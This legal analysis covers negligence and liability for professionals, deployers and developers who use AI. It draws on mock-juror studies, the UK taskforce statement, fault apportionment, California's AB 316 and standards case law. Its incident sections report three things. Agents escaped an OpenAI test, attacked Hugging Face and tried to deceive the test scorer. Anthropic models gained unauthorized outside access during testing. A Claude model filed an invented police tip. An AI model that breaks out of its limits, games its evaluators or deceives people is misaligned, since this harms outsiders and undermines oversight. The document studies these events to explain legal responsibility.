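### What guidance asks of doctors and hospitals

Doctors cannot look up whether a diagnosis is real, as lawyers can with a case in the law reports, so the most specific medical guidance covers ambient scribes, whose output a doctor can check from memory. These tools listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, usually with a language model. In guidance from April 2025, NHS England asks clinicians to review and correct the draft before acting on it, and asks hospitals to assess clinical safety and data protection before introducing the tool.

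In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI. They recommend that hospitals adopt a policy on AI, test tools on their own patients' data where they can, monitor the tools after launch, report safety incidents confidentially and train staff. The guidance is voluntary and covers all kinds of medical AI.

Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) recommends that doctors who ask a chatbot about a diagnosis or treatment record why they used it, what they asked, how they applied the answer to the particular patient and why they agreed with it. This is a law firm's advice rather than a medical standard, and a busy doctor is unlikely to write all of it down for every question. Software can save the question and answer automatically. The doctor's own reasons are harder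 to record but more valuable, because an expert witness will assess her judgment rather than the chatbot's.

A hospital cannot leave these checks to its doctors. In England, an NHS trust, which runs a group of hospitals, has a non-delegable duty to its patients, so it stays responsible for their care no matter who or what it uses to provide it. Clyde & Co concludes that a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the AI tool was defective. But if the doctor reasonably relied on the tool, the patient may have no negligence claim against the doctor.

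### Experiments with mock jurors

No reported verdict shows how jurors treat a doctor who relied on a language model. In experiments on other kinds of medical AI, members of the public have read about a hypothetical case and said whether the doctor was at fault.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a story in which an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, doctors who rejected the advice and provided standard care gained no similar advantage.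 Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer concluded that tort law is unlikely to discourage doctors from using such tools.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied software that looks for abnormalities in scans. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 participants each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or cancer. In one version the radiologist used no AI. In the others, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. For the brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had missed it too, and 73% when the AI had found it. That last figure fell to about 49% among participants who also learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

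That last result may be the most useful to a defendant. As with OpenAI's self-harm flags, most warnings of a rare problem can be false alarms. If 1% of scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest, about five flags in six are wrong, so a competent radiologist must dismiss most of them. Patients without a bleed have no reason to sue, so juries hear only about flags that were right. To a jury that isn't told the false-alarm rate, the radiologist seems to have ignored a reliable warning.

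A 2026 follow-up by the same team varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found him at fault when he read it only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when he read it twice. He missed the bleed in both cases. Jurors evidently give credit for the extra care, whether or not a second reading catches more bleeds.

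These studies are better evidence of how jurors react than of who would win at trial. AJMC (2026) notes that the follow-up study cannot predict real outcomes. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together. Language models also differ from scan-reading software, because they explain their answers in fluent prose and doctors can question them. A jury might excuse a doctor more readily for believing a well-argued answer, or less readily because she could have asked a follow-up question and did not.

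### The UK legal statement

The fullest official discussion of professionals' use of AI is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on AI harms, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted. It was finalised in July 2026, following a consultation draft. The statement is not binding (Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof*, 2026), but the taskforce points out that English judges have directly adopted its earlier statements on other technologies.

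At paragraph 62, the drafters explain that a court will need expert evidence of what a reasonable professional doing the specific task should have done, and will take account of any guidance from regulators. What care requires is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". They do give examples of likely failures, which Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes at length:

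- using a system for client work without proper due diligence, particularly if it is new or its provider is untested;
- failing to ensure that someone has tested it sufficiently for the task;
- being unable to explain to the client, at least in broad terms, how it works;
- putting confidential information into an insecure system;
- failing to oversee its output, which may include looking for errors and biases.

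Most of these checks come before the model has answered anything. They go further than the rule on citations, which lets a lawyer use any tool she likes if she reads the sources afterwards. The difference makes sense because the quality of the tool matters little when a professional can fully check the output, but otherwise she has to rely partly on evidence about the tool, and an expert will ask what evidence she had.

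The drafters also state that a professional can be liable for failing to use AI when a reasonable professional would have used it. Their example at paragraph 67 is a radiologist who does not use an AI system that is effective at identifying tumors. Under *Bolitho*, a court could find this negligent if the radiologist's decision did not withstand logical analysis. Another example is a solicitor in a large commercial case who fails to advise the client to consider an AI-assisted document review tool. This duty is narrower because the solicitor only has to raise the option. Shoosmiths observes that some clients may prefer to give up a benefit of AI to avoid a risk.

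### Liability for using AI and for not using it

In a 2024 speech to negligence lawyers, *Damned if you do and damned if you don't*, Sir Geoffrey Vos, then the head of civil justice in England and Wales, predicted claims both against professionals who use AI badly and against those who refuse to use it, such as an auditor who misses a fraud that an available tool would have found (Vos, 2024). A radiologist may face both kinds of claim over the same kind of software. A patient harmed by a procedure that she ordered because of a false alarm can say that she deferred to a machine. If she overrides a correct warning, Bernstein's results suggest that jurors will judge her more harshly than if she had never used the software.

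At present, professionals face less legal risk from declining to use a language model than from relying on one. *Bolam* protects either choice as long as a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same, and for most uses some responsible professionals use models while others do not. A patient who sued over a failure to use a model would also have to prove that it would have given the right answer in her case, which is hard when a model's outputs vary. Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) argues that greater average accuracy is not enough to create a duty to use and follow an AI device, because a professional may know too little about the device for it to be unreasonable to refuse.

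That argument is stronger against a duty to follow a tool than against a duty to consult one, and it weakens as evidence about the tool accumulates. *Helling* shows how a claim over failing to use AI could succeed even before most of a profession has adopted the tool. The tool would have to be inexpensive, reliable and unlikely to do harm, like the glaucoma test in that case. Software that checks a prescription for dangerous drug combinations nearly meets that standard, but a chatbot that suggests diagnoses does not, because its false suggestions can lead to unnecessary tests and treatment.

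Vos also foresaw that some outputs would become too expensive or impossible for humans to check, and asked how a court would decide that 99% accuracy is good enough and 95% is not. Document review offers a partial answer. In *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* (2016), England's High Court approved the use of software to sort more than three million documents by relevance, too many to check one by one. Lawyers can test such software by reading a random sample of the documents it rejected. If 10 of 2,000 sampled documents turn out to be relevant, then about 0.5% of the rejected pile is probably relevant, or some 10,000 documents out of two million. The lawyer can compare that with what human reviewers would miss and decide whether to search again. If she were sued for negligence, her defense would depend on the sample and on what she did about the result.

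## How is responsibility divided among developer, deployer and user?

A lawyer who uses document-review software depends on the company that built it, as does a hospital that buys an ambient scribe. When a tool and the person using it both contribute to an injury, each defendant is liable for its own lack of care, and the jury divides the fault among them.

### One injury and three defendants

In a variation on the pharmacy example, a man wants to give his mother a common painkiller, but she takes a blood thinner. The pharmacy's chatbot keeps referring him to the pharmacist, so he falsely tells it that he is a nurse. It then says the combination is safe, he gives her the tablets, and she suffers internal bleeding. The vendor that trained the model knew from its own tests that the model became less cautious with anyone who claimed to be a clinician, but it didn't tell its business customers.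 The pharmacy had instructed the chatbot to take users at their word and had never tested how it responded to false claims.

The mother can sue the developer, the deployer and her son. Her son's lie does not excuse the companies if they should have expected it, and people often lie to chatbots. The companies would have a better defense if he had meant to poison her, because a court might then call his act a superseding cause, meaning one so deliberate or unexpected that it relieves them of liability.

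Suppose the jury awards $200,000 for medical bills and $100,000 for pain, and assigns 50% of the fault to the pharmacy, 20% to the vendor and 30% to the son. If neither the vendor nor the son can pay, the amount the mother can collect from the pharmacy depends on which state's law applies.

| Rule | The pharmacy pays |
|---|---|
| Several liability: each defendant owes only its own share | $150,000 |
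| California's mixed rule: each owes all the financial loss but only its own share of the pain award | $250,000 |
| Joint and several liability: each owes everything | $300,000 |

A defendant that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the others, but will recover it only if they can pay. If the son had taken the tablets himself, his 30% share of the fault would reduce his award. Many states would award him nothing if his share were more than half, and a few would award him nothing if he were at fault at all.

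### What the vendor owes

American product law holds the maker of a component liable in fewer circumstances than the maker of the finished product. The component maker is liable if the component is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and that integration made the product defective. The second ground kept Google in the *Garcia* case. A vendor that only sells access to a general-purpose model can argue that it had no part in designing the pharmacy's chatbot. That argument is much weaker if the vendor's engineers helped write the chatbot's instructions.

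Warnings also shift fault from supplier to buyer. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn end users by warning a knowledgeable buyer, if it actually and reasonably relies on the buyer to pass the warning on. If the vendor had told the pharmacy about the problem with supposed clinicians, most of the vendor's 20% would probably have shifted to the pharmacy. A general warning that outputs may be wrong would have shifted less, because the pharmacy would not have learned from it what to fix.

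### Choosing and supervising a vendor

The pharmacy has to take care in choosing a vendor. It cannot inspect the model's training, but it can ask the vendor how the model performed on questions about medicines and whether the vendor will give notice before changing it. Even after choosing well, the pharmacy, as the deployer, still has to check what it can see for itself.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that all four incidents Anthropic found came from evaluations built by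 the same partner. The partner may have been careless, but that would not clear Anthropic, its customer, in a negligence suit, because Anthropic could have discovered the connection in seconds by trying to load an outside web page from inside the environment.

### What contracts and insurance change

A contract between the vendor and the pharmacy determines which of them ultimately pays. It does not reduce what the mother can claim, because she never agreed to it.

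The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 divide liability in the usual way. The vendor indemnifies its customers, covering their legal costs and damages, if someone claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property, but not if a wrong answer injures a patient. The customer, in turn, typically indemnifies the vendor against claims that arise from prohibited uses or from the customer's own application. Each vendor also caps its liability, generally at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a pharmacy chain buying through a website usually cannot.

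Suppose the pharmacy is in a state with joint and several liability and has paid the mother the full $300,000. The vendor's 20% share is $60,000. If the pharmacy paid $24,000 in fees that year and the cap covers its claim against the vendor, it recovers only $24,000 of that share. It bears the other $36,000, along with whatever the son cannot pay. If the pharmacy also promised to indemnify the vendor for claims about its chatbot, it may recover nothing from the vendor.

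The pharmacy would then turn to its insurer. Lior (2024) argued in *Holding AI Accountable* that liability insurance had withstood the arrival of AI as well as traditional tort doctrines had. That claim became harder to defend in January 2026, when Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, while a narrower version removes cover only for wrongs such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an "absolute" exclusion, applying to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals.

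Other insurers sell AI-specific cover. Since 2025, Armilla has offered a policy through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when a system performs worse than it did in initial testing, for example when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Munich Re also insures the performance of AI systems, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, ties its cover for AI agents to an audit. Deployers need to check closely what triggers a payout, because a policy that pays when average accuracy falls would not help the pharmacy if its chatbot's accuracy stayed the same but one wrong answer put a customer in the hospital.

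Insurance, unlike the vendor's contract, can affect whether the victim is paid. If a small pharmacy has few assets and its policy excludes generative AI, the mother may win a judgment she cannot collect.

### AB 316 and the autonomy defense

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule is in Civil Code section 1714.46, added by AB 316, and applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. In the example, that covers the vendor, the pharmacy and the son.

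Under AB 316, defendants may still raise any other affirmative defense, offer evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault. Amendments of September 2025 clarified which defenses and evidence remain, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316*, an analysis for the Senate floor. The statute does not create a new duty, so the plaintiff still has to prove carelessness. Labor unions supported the bill, and TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

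The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted", and its narrowness matters more. The statute bars the argument that software made its own choice, which was already weak, as the Air Canada case had shown. It expressly leaves room for the stronger argument that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do, and a defense lawyer can use much of the same evidence to support it. How much the statute achieves will depend on how strictly judges define foreseeability, which they will have to do in cases involving AI agents.

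### Who acts when an agent acts?

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider who is responsible for an AI agent's acts, and it did so under a hacking statute. Amazon objected to Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, which has an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for customers. The Assistant sends screenshots of the customer's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity more than once that its agent was not welcome.

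The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who intentionally accesses its computers without authorization, if the losses reach $5,000 in a year. A trial judge thought Amazon was likely to win and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent, the Assistant, out of customers' accounts. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated that order. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or an organization, and the court held that the Assistant is a tool. On the evidence so far, it concluded that the customer, rather than Perplexity, was entering Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, because Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's directly.

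The court also had a reason that does not apply to negligence. The Act is mainly a criminal law, so judges resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favor, and Amazon's reading might have made ordinary shoppers criminals. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests that the decision may give developers some protection. However, the court expressly left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims", and said that a company with more control over its agent might be the one gaining access.

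Who performed the act matters less in a negligence case. If the Assistant ordered the wrong medicine, the shopper could be at fault for giving it careless instructions, and Perplexity could also be at fault for releasing it without a confirmation step. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning also assumes that the user asked for something specific, so it is of little help when an agent does something nobody requested.

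### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its unreleased models could hack, and had reduced their tendency to refuse for that purpose. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that outside investigators identified about 1,200 agents communicating on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

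OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user at once, so it could not pass the blame to another party in one of those roles. The federal hacking law would still be hard to apply, because it requires intentional access and OpenAI did not intend the attack. Negligence does not require that intent, so the questions would be what OpenAI should have foreseen and what it did once there were signs of trouble.

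OpenAI had reason to foresee an attack, even though the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw. It was testing the models' ability to find such flaws, and had isolated them because they might attack something outside. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that about a month before 27 June, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. Staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, and the attack on Hugging Face peaked two weeks later.

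Cecil Abungu, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026) that a harm should not count as unforeseeable merely because an agent reached it by a novel or obscure route. Under this approach, courts would use broad categories that favor plaintiffs to decide whether a duty exists, and would leave detailed examination of the facts for breach and proximate cause. The approach suits this case well because an attack on an outside company was the obvious danger, and the particular flaw only determined how it happened. At the breach stage, OpenAI could still try to show that its isolation was as strong as a reasonable laboratory would have made it.

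OpenAI's position is weaker on detection. Hugging Face found the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, a week after the attack's peak. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is true of the 19 July alert, but the statement omitted how late the alert came. OpenAI's later technical report acknowledged that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response. A plaintiff would quote that line, though OpenAI attributed it to hindsight, and a jury is supposed to judge the 27 June decision by what the staff knew that day.

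### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI systems as science fiction, and AB 316 reflects the same thinking. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's public assurances that it tested such models in secure conditions were misleading.

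Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which is interference with a right that a community shares. The state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Hugging Face's loss seems to consist largely of the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, so it would have difficulty with a negligence claim, where courts are wary of awarding damages for purely financial losses. The state is not suing in negligence and does not have to prove such a loss.

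The evidence could help later negligence plaintiffs. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If the larger number is right, losses of control before July would show that OpenAI had notice, while later ones would bear on how well it responded. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. The reply may make OpenAI look no worse than its competitors, but OpenAI should have foreseen a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

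### The false police tip

Anthropic's incident was much smaller and is closer to what an ordinary deployer might face. On 18 July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave none. According to Anthropic's report of 9 October, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

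Nobody at Anthropic could have predicted that its model would pose as a witness to a murder, but it was foreseeable that an agent performing tasks on random web pages would eventually submit a form that somebody took seriously. Anthropic could have forbidden all submissions or run the exercise on saved copies of the pages. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of banned ones, because forgetting an item stops the agent from doing something useful instead of letting it do something harmful.

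Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". The delay did no apparent damage that could support a negligence claim, because the police system had marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. If detectives had detained someone because of the tip, each day that Anthropic failed to notice it would have made the harm worse. Late detection can be a separate act of carelessness, because a company that could not have prevented an agent's mistake may still have been able to limit its effects.

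Besides the false tip, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a second unintended action, in which a model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped first. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. This restriction is a heavy burden for a company that needs realistic tests, and most deployers of agents could not accept it because their agents have to act on live systems to be useful.

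### When careful use still harms strangers

Hawthorne writes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that if reasonable care in using agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties, companies and users must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework at all.

Suppose a company's agents would cause outsiders $1 million of harm a year. Precautions costing $300,000 would prevent $800,000 of it, but preventing the rest would cost $2 million. Learned Hand's formula requires only the $300,000 precautions. A company that takes them pays nothing toward the remaining $200,000 of harm, so the outsiders who suffer it bear the loss.

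This is how negligence law treats every useful activity, including driving and surgery, so leftover risk alone does not discredit it. But a surgical patient accepts some risk in the hope of getting well, and drivers expose one another to similar dangers. Hugging Face's customers had no such bargain with OpenAI. The events of 2026 are still poor evidence for Hawthorne's premise, because in each of them somebody omitted a fairly inexpensive precaution or ignored a warning, and ordinary negligence law can deal with that.

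Strict liability would make the company pay the $200,000. American courts already impose it on abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. These criteria come very close to Hawthorne's concern. A pharmacy's ordering agent would not meet them, since such agents are increasingly common and rarely injure anyone. Testing a hacking model with reduced safeguards is a better candidate, but only if it is likely to cause physical harm, for example by disabling a hospital's systems.

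Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has long argued for extending this category to the training and deployment of advanced AI. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes that would hold companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would go further for physical injuries, requiring manufacturers and deployers to pay for every such injury arising from the use of AI, regardless of fault. Under that rule, the pharmacy and its vendor would owe the mother compensation even if both had been careful and her son had lied. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) warns against applying strict liability to all AI. The warning seems right for the many uses in which a person still checks the output, because the user may be able to take the most effective precaution.

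Vicarious liability is a narrower change. An employer pays for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, 2024) argues that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Since software has no intentions, the law would judge its conduct by an objective standard, such as whether the act would have been careless if an employee had done it. A temporary worker who sent the police an invented sighting would plainly have been at fault, so Anthropic would be responsible however it had drafted its instructions.

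Treating an AI agent like an employee has its own problems. An employer is liable only for acts within the scope of the job, and a company could argue that breaking into Hugging Face was not part of the agent's job. A court would have to decide whether that kind of overreach was a typical risk of the work, and whose agent it was, since the developer and the deployer both exercise some control. An employer is liable for a single careless act by an otherwise excellent employee, and there is no obvious reason to treat software better, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall than the employee it replaced.

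*Just Strict Liability* suggests keeping negligence for people who use technology to supplement their own work, as with driver-assistance systems, and applying strict liability to those who use it to replace themselves, as with driverless cars. Under this approach, a doctor who consults a model would be liable only for negligence, while a pharmacy that lets an agent fill orders unsupervised would be strictly liable.

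Defenders of negligence think existing law is adequate. Brian MacKenzie, a retired judge, argues in *AI Tort Liability* (2025) that courts have long used its principles to evaluate dangerous conduct and can use them for agents. Rachum-Twaig (2020) may offer the strongest practical version of this view, proposing fixed minimum duties to monitor a system, build in an emergency brake and keep supplying fixes. A company would be presumed negligent if it failed any of these duties, and would otherwise face the ordinary rules. In a case over the Hugging Face intrusion, the presumption would spare a plaintiff most of the argument about what OpenAI could have foreseen, because OpenAI's monitoring did not reveal the attack until after the victim had announced it.

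Under fixed duties, strangers would still bear the $200,000 loss. For deployers, vicarious liability is the most convincing way to deal with that loss, at least where an AI agent does a job that an employee would otherwise do. Automating the job would then leave the victim no worse off, and judges already know how to answer the question they would face. Strict liability is easier to justify for laboratories that run dangerous tests, since outsiders cannot protect themselves from an experiment they don't know about. Neither rule is settled law for AI agents.

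## Do voluntary frameworks and industry checklists set the legal standard?

A company that deploys a language model can follow published guidance on managing the risks. The best-known American guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, covers similar topics, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. Both are voluntary, although some statutes now attach legal effects to them. If a customer is hurt, a company that followed one will cite that as evidence of reasonable care, and the customer's lawyer will cite any recommendation the company skipped as evidence that it did not take reasonable care. Courts have often heard both arguments in cases unrelated to AI.

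### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs Montrose and Hooper were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, around midnight on 8 March in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and two of the barges sank off New Jersey. Radio forecasts from Arlington had predicted rising winds. Four other tows had put in at the breakwater on the afternoon of 8 March, at least three of them after their masters received a forecast. The Montrose and the Hooper missed the forecasts because the only radios on board belonged to the crews and did not work. The tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

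In the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugs liable for lacking working radios, even though most tug companies did not supply them. A suitable radio cost little, worked reasonably well if maintained, and gave towed barges a great deal of protection. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

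Hand's opinion is narrower than lawyers often suggest when they cite the case as condemning the custom of an entire industry. In the text that Whitney reproduces for an economics course in *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand found "no custom at all" on radio sets, because some tugs had them and others did not. He reasoned that when some people have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others too slack. He also stated the principle that a whole calling may lag, but he did not need it to decide the case.

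The difference matters for language models because many safeguards are now about as common as radios were on tugs in 1928. If some pharmacies already send questions about drug interactions to a pharmacist, a customer injured by a pharmacy that does not can rely on what Hand actually decided. A customer who proposes a safeguard that nobody has tried needs Hand's broader principle, and will find it harder to persuade a jury that the safeguard was practical. The same principle can also require a professional to adopt AI. *What To Know As Legal Duty To Consider AI Takes Shape* (Frank and Costa, 2026) describes the British taskforce's statement on failing to use AI as an application of ordinary negligence law.

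### How much custom and compliance count

Custom can also help the injured person. In July 1976 the glass door of Vincent Trimarco's bathtub shattered and cut him severely. The door was ordinary glass that looked just like safety glass. His expert testified that shatterproof materials had been in common use for bathtub enclosures since the early 1950s. The landlords' managing agent agreed that, since at least 1965, landlords who replaced such glass had customarily used plastic or safety glass.

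Judge Fuchsberg of New York's highest court explained in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982) why such evidence is powerful. A custom reflects the experience of many people, shows that a precaution works in practice, and gives everyone else in the business a chance to learn of it. A custom need not be universal, but it must be well enough defined that the defendant knew or should have known of it. The jury must still decide whether the custom is itself reasonable. Fuchsberg quoted Justice Holmes's statement that "what ought to be done is fixed by a standard of reasonable prudence", whether or not people usually comply with it.

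An intermediate court had overturned Trimarco's $240,000 judgment and dismissed his case. Fuchsberg's court revived the case because the evidence of custom was enough to support a verdict for Trimarco. It ordered a new trial instead of restoring the judgment because the trial judge had let the jury hear about a New York statute that required safety glass only in doors installed after July 1973. Trimarco's door was older, and although the judge had warned the jurors that the statute did not apply to it, Fuchsberg thought the evidence had prejudiced the landlords. A pharmacy could object on similar grounds if a customer's expert read the jury a list of precautions written for the laboratories that train models.

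Under section 295A of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, custom is a factor in judging negligence, but it is not controlling where a reasonable person would not follow it. The institute's newer Restatement, quoted in Open Casebook, likewise treats compliance with custom as evidence of care that "does not preclude a finding of negligence". Section 288C of the Restatement (Second) applies the same reasoning to statutes and regulations, so a defendant who obeyed the law can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have done more.

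Breaking a safety regulation usually has a much greater effect in court than obeying one. According to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, courts have treated violations as negligence per se and compliance as mere evidence. Critics have urged courts and legislatures to give compliance more weight, but the drafters of the Restatement on product liability declined. Even a violation must have some logical connection to the alleged carelessness. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a man who practiced medicine without a license injured a patient, and New York's highest court held that the missing license did not show that he had treated her carelessly. By the same logic, the lack of an ISO certificate does little to explain why a pharmacy's chatbot approved a dangerous combination of drugs.

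If a binding regulation normally sets only a minimum standard of care, following a voluntary framework can hardly count for more than complying with a regulation. Legislation can give a defendant stronger protection. Congress can displace state negligence law altogether (preemption), and the Supreme Court has held that it did so for some claims about medical devices approved by federal regulators. A state can also pass a statute that presumes a company was careful if it met a particular standard, but a framework has neither effect by itself.

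### A survey of 107 decisions

These rules come from a handful of famous cases, and courts might apply them differently to technical standards. Hurwitz and Lu looked for a pattern by searching Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near the word "liability". They read the results, kept 107 decisions that discussed standards in a relevant way, and wrote summaries and memos on the issues in each.

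They then gave this material and a detailed outline to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which looked for further patterns and drafted the parts of the article that report the survey and apply it to AI. People reviewed and revised the draft before publication. The prompts included "sanity checks". In one, they asked ChatGPT whether it was making anything up. In another, they told it that at least one citation was wrong and asked it to find an example. At least one error remained in a footnote, which cites *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*, a name that combines two separate cases cited elsewhere in the article. The mistake does not affect the main finding, which agrees with older law, but a lawyer should check the individual cases before relying on them.

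Hurwitz and Lu find that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive, and that noncompliance alone rarely establishes liability. They give no tally of outcomes and warn that their sample is too limited for statistical analysis. The sample also leaves out unreported decisions, and therefore most settlements and jury verdicts. "Almost never" thus describes how judges treat standards in their opinions, not how often companies that comply win, since a jury can find a standard persuasive even when it is free to ignore it.

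The more useful result for a deployer is a set of seven questions that recur in the decisions.

| Question | An answer from the survey |
|---|---|
| What kind of claim is it? | Pennsylvania bars evidence of compliance in design-defect cases, because it draws attention from the product to the maker's conduct |
| What is the standard supposed to prove? | A court allowed a later standard on stability as evidence that a safer lift had been feasible |
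| Who wrote it, and how? | One court trusted ISO standards because of the process behind them; another doubted that a standards committee represented a broad cross-section |
| Does it apply to this defendant and this risk? | A court excluded a standard on using hammers, because jurors might have thought it bound the user |
| When did it appear? | A standard from 1975 could not by itself prove what was widely known in 1974 |
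| Is the real dispute about an expert's method? | A court excluded the opinion of an expert who had mentioned a safety standard but never applied it |
| Has a law made it more than evidence? | A Michigan statute shielded the makers of federally approved drugs from liability, with some exceptions |

If the pharmacy's expert testifies that the company followed the NIST framework, the customer's lawyer can ask whether the framework covers wrong answers about medicines and whether the expert has examined how the pharmacy applied it to this chatbot. American judges screen expert testimony for reliability before the jury hears it, so a judge may exclude the opinion if the expert has seen only the company's policy documents.

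Compliance helps more against punitive damages, which punish a defendant for something worse than carelessness. Several of the surveyed courts treated it as evidence that the company had not consciously disregarded a danger. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, cites as an exception a company that followed industry standards but knew about a remaining risk and failed to warn of it or fix it.

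Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat AI standards with more caution than the older engineering standards in their sample. Railroads and carmakers wrote most of their standards after decades of accidents and based them on what they had learned. Standards bodies are writing AI frameworks before much comparable experience exists. Wide adoption of an AI framework would still show that its recommendations are practical, but it would be weaker evidence that they are enough.

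### What the frameworks recommend

Hurwitz and Lu sort the documents called AI "standards" into four families. The first consists of process standards, such as the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, which describe how an organization should identify risks, test systems and keep records. The second consists of technical tests and benchmarks for qualities such as accuracy, bias and security. Many of these are still informal documents, such as the reports that developers publish with a new model. The third covers operations after launch, including monitoring, age checks, incident response and human review. The fourth governs what companies may say about their products in labels and advertising.

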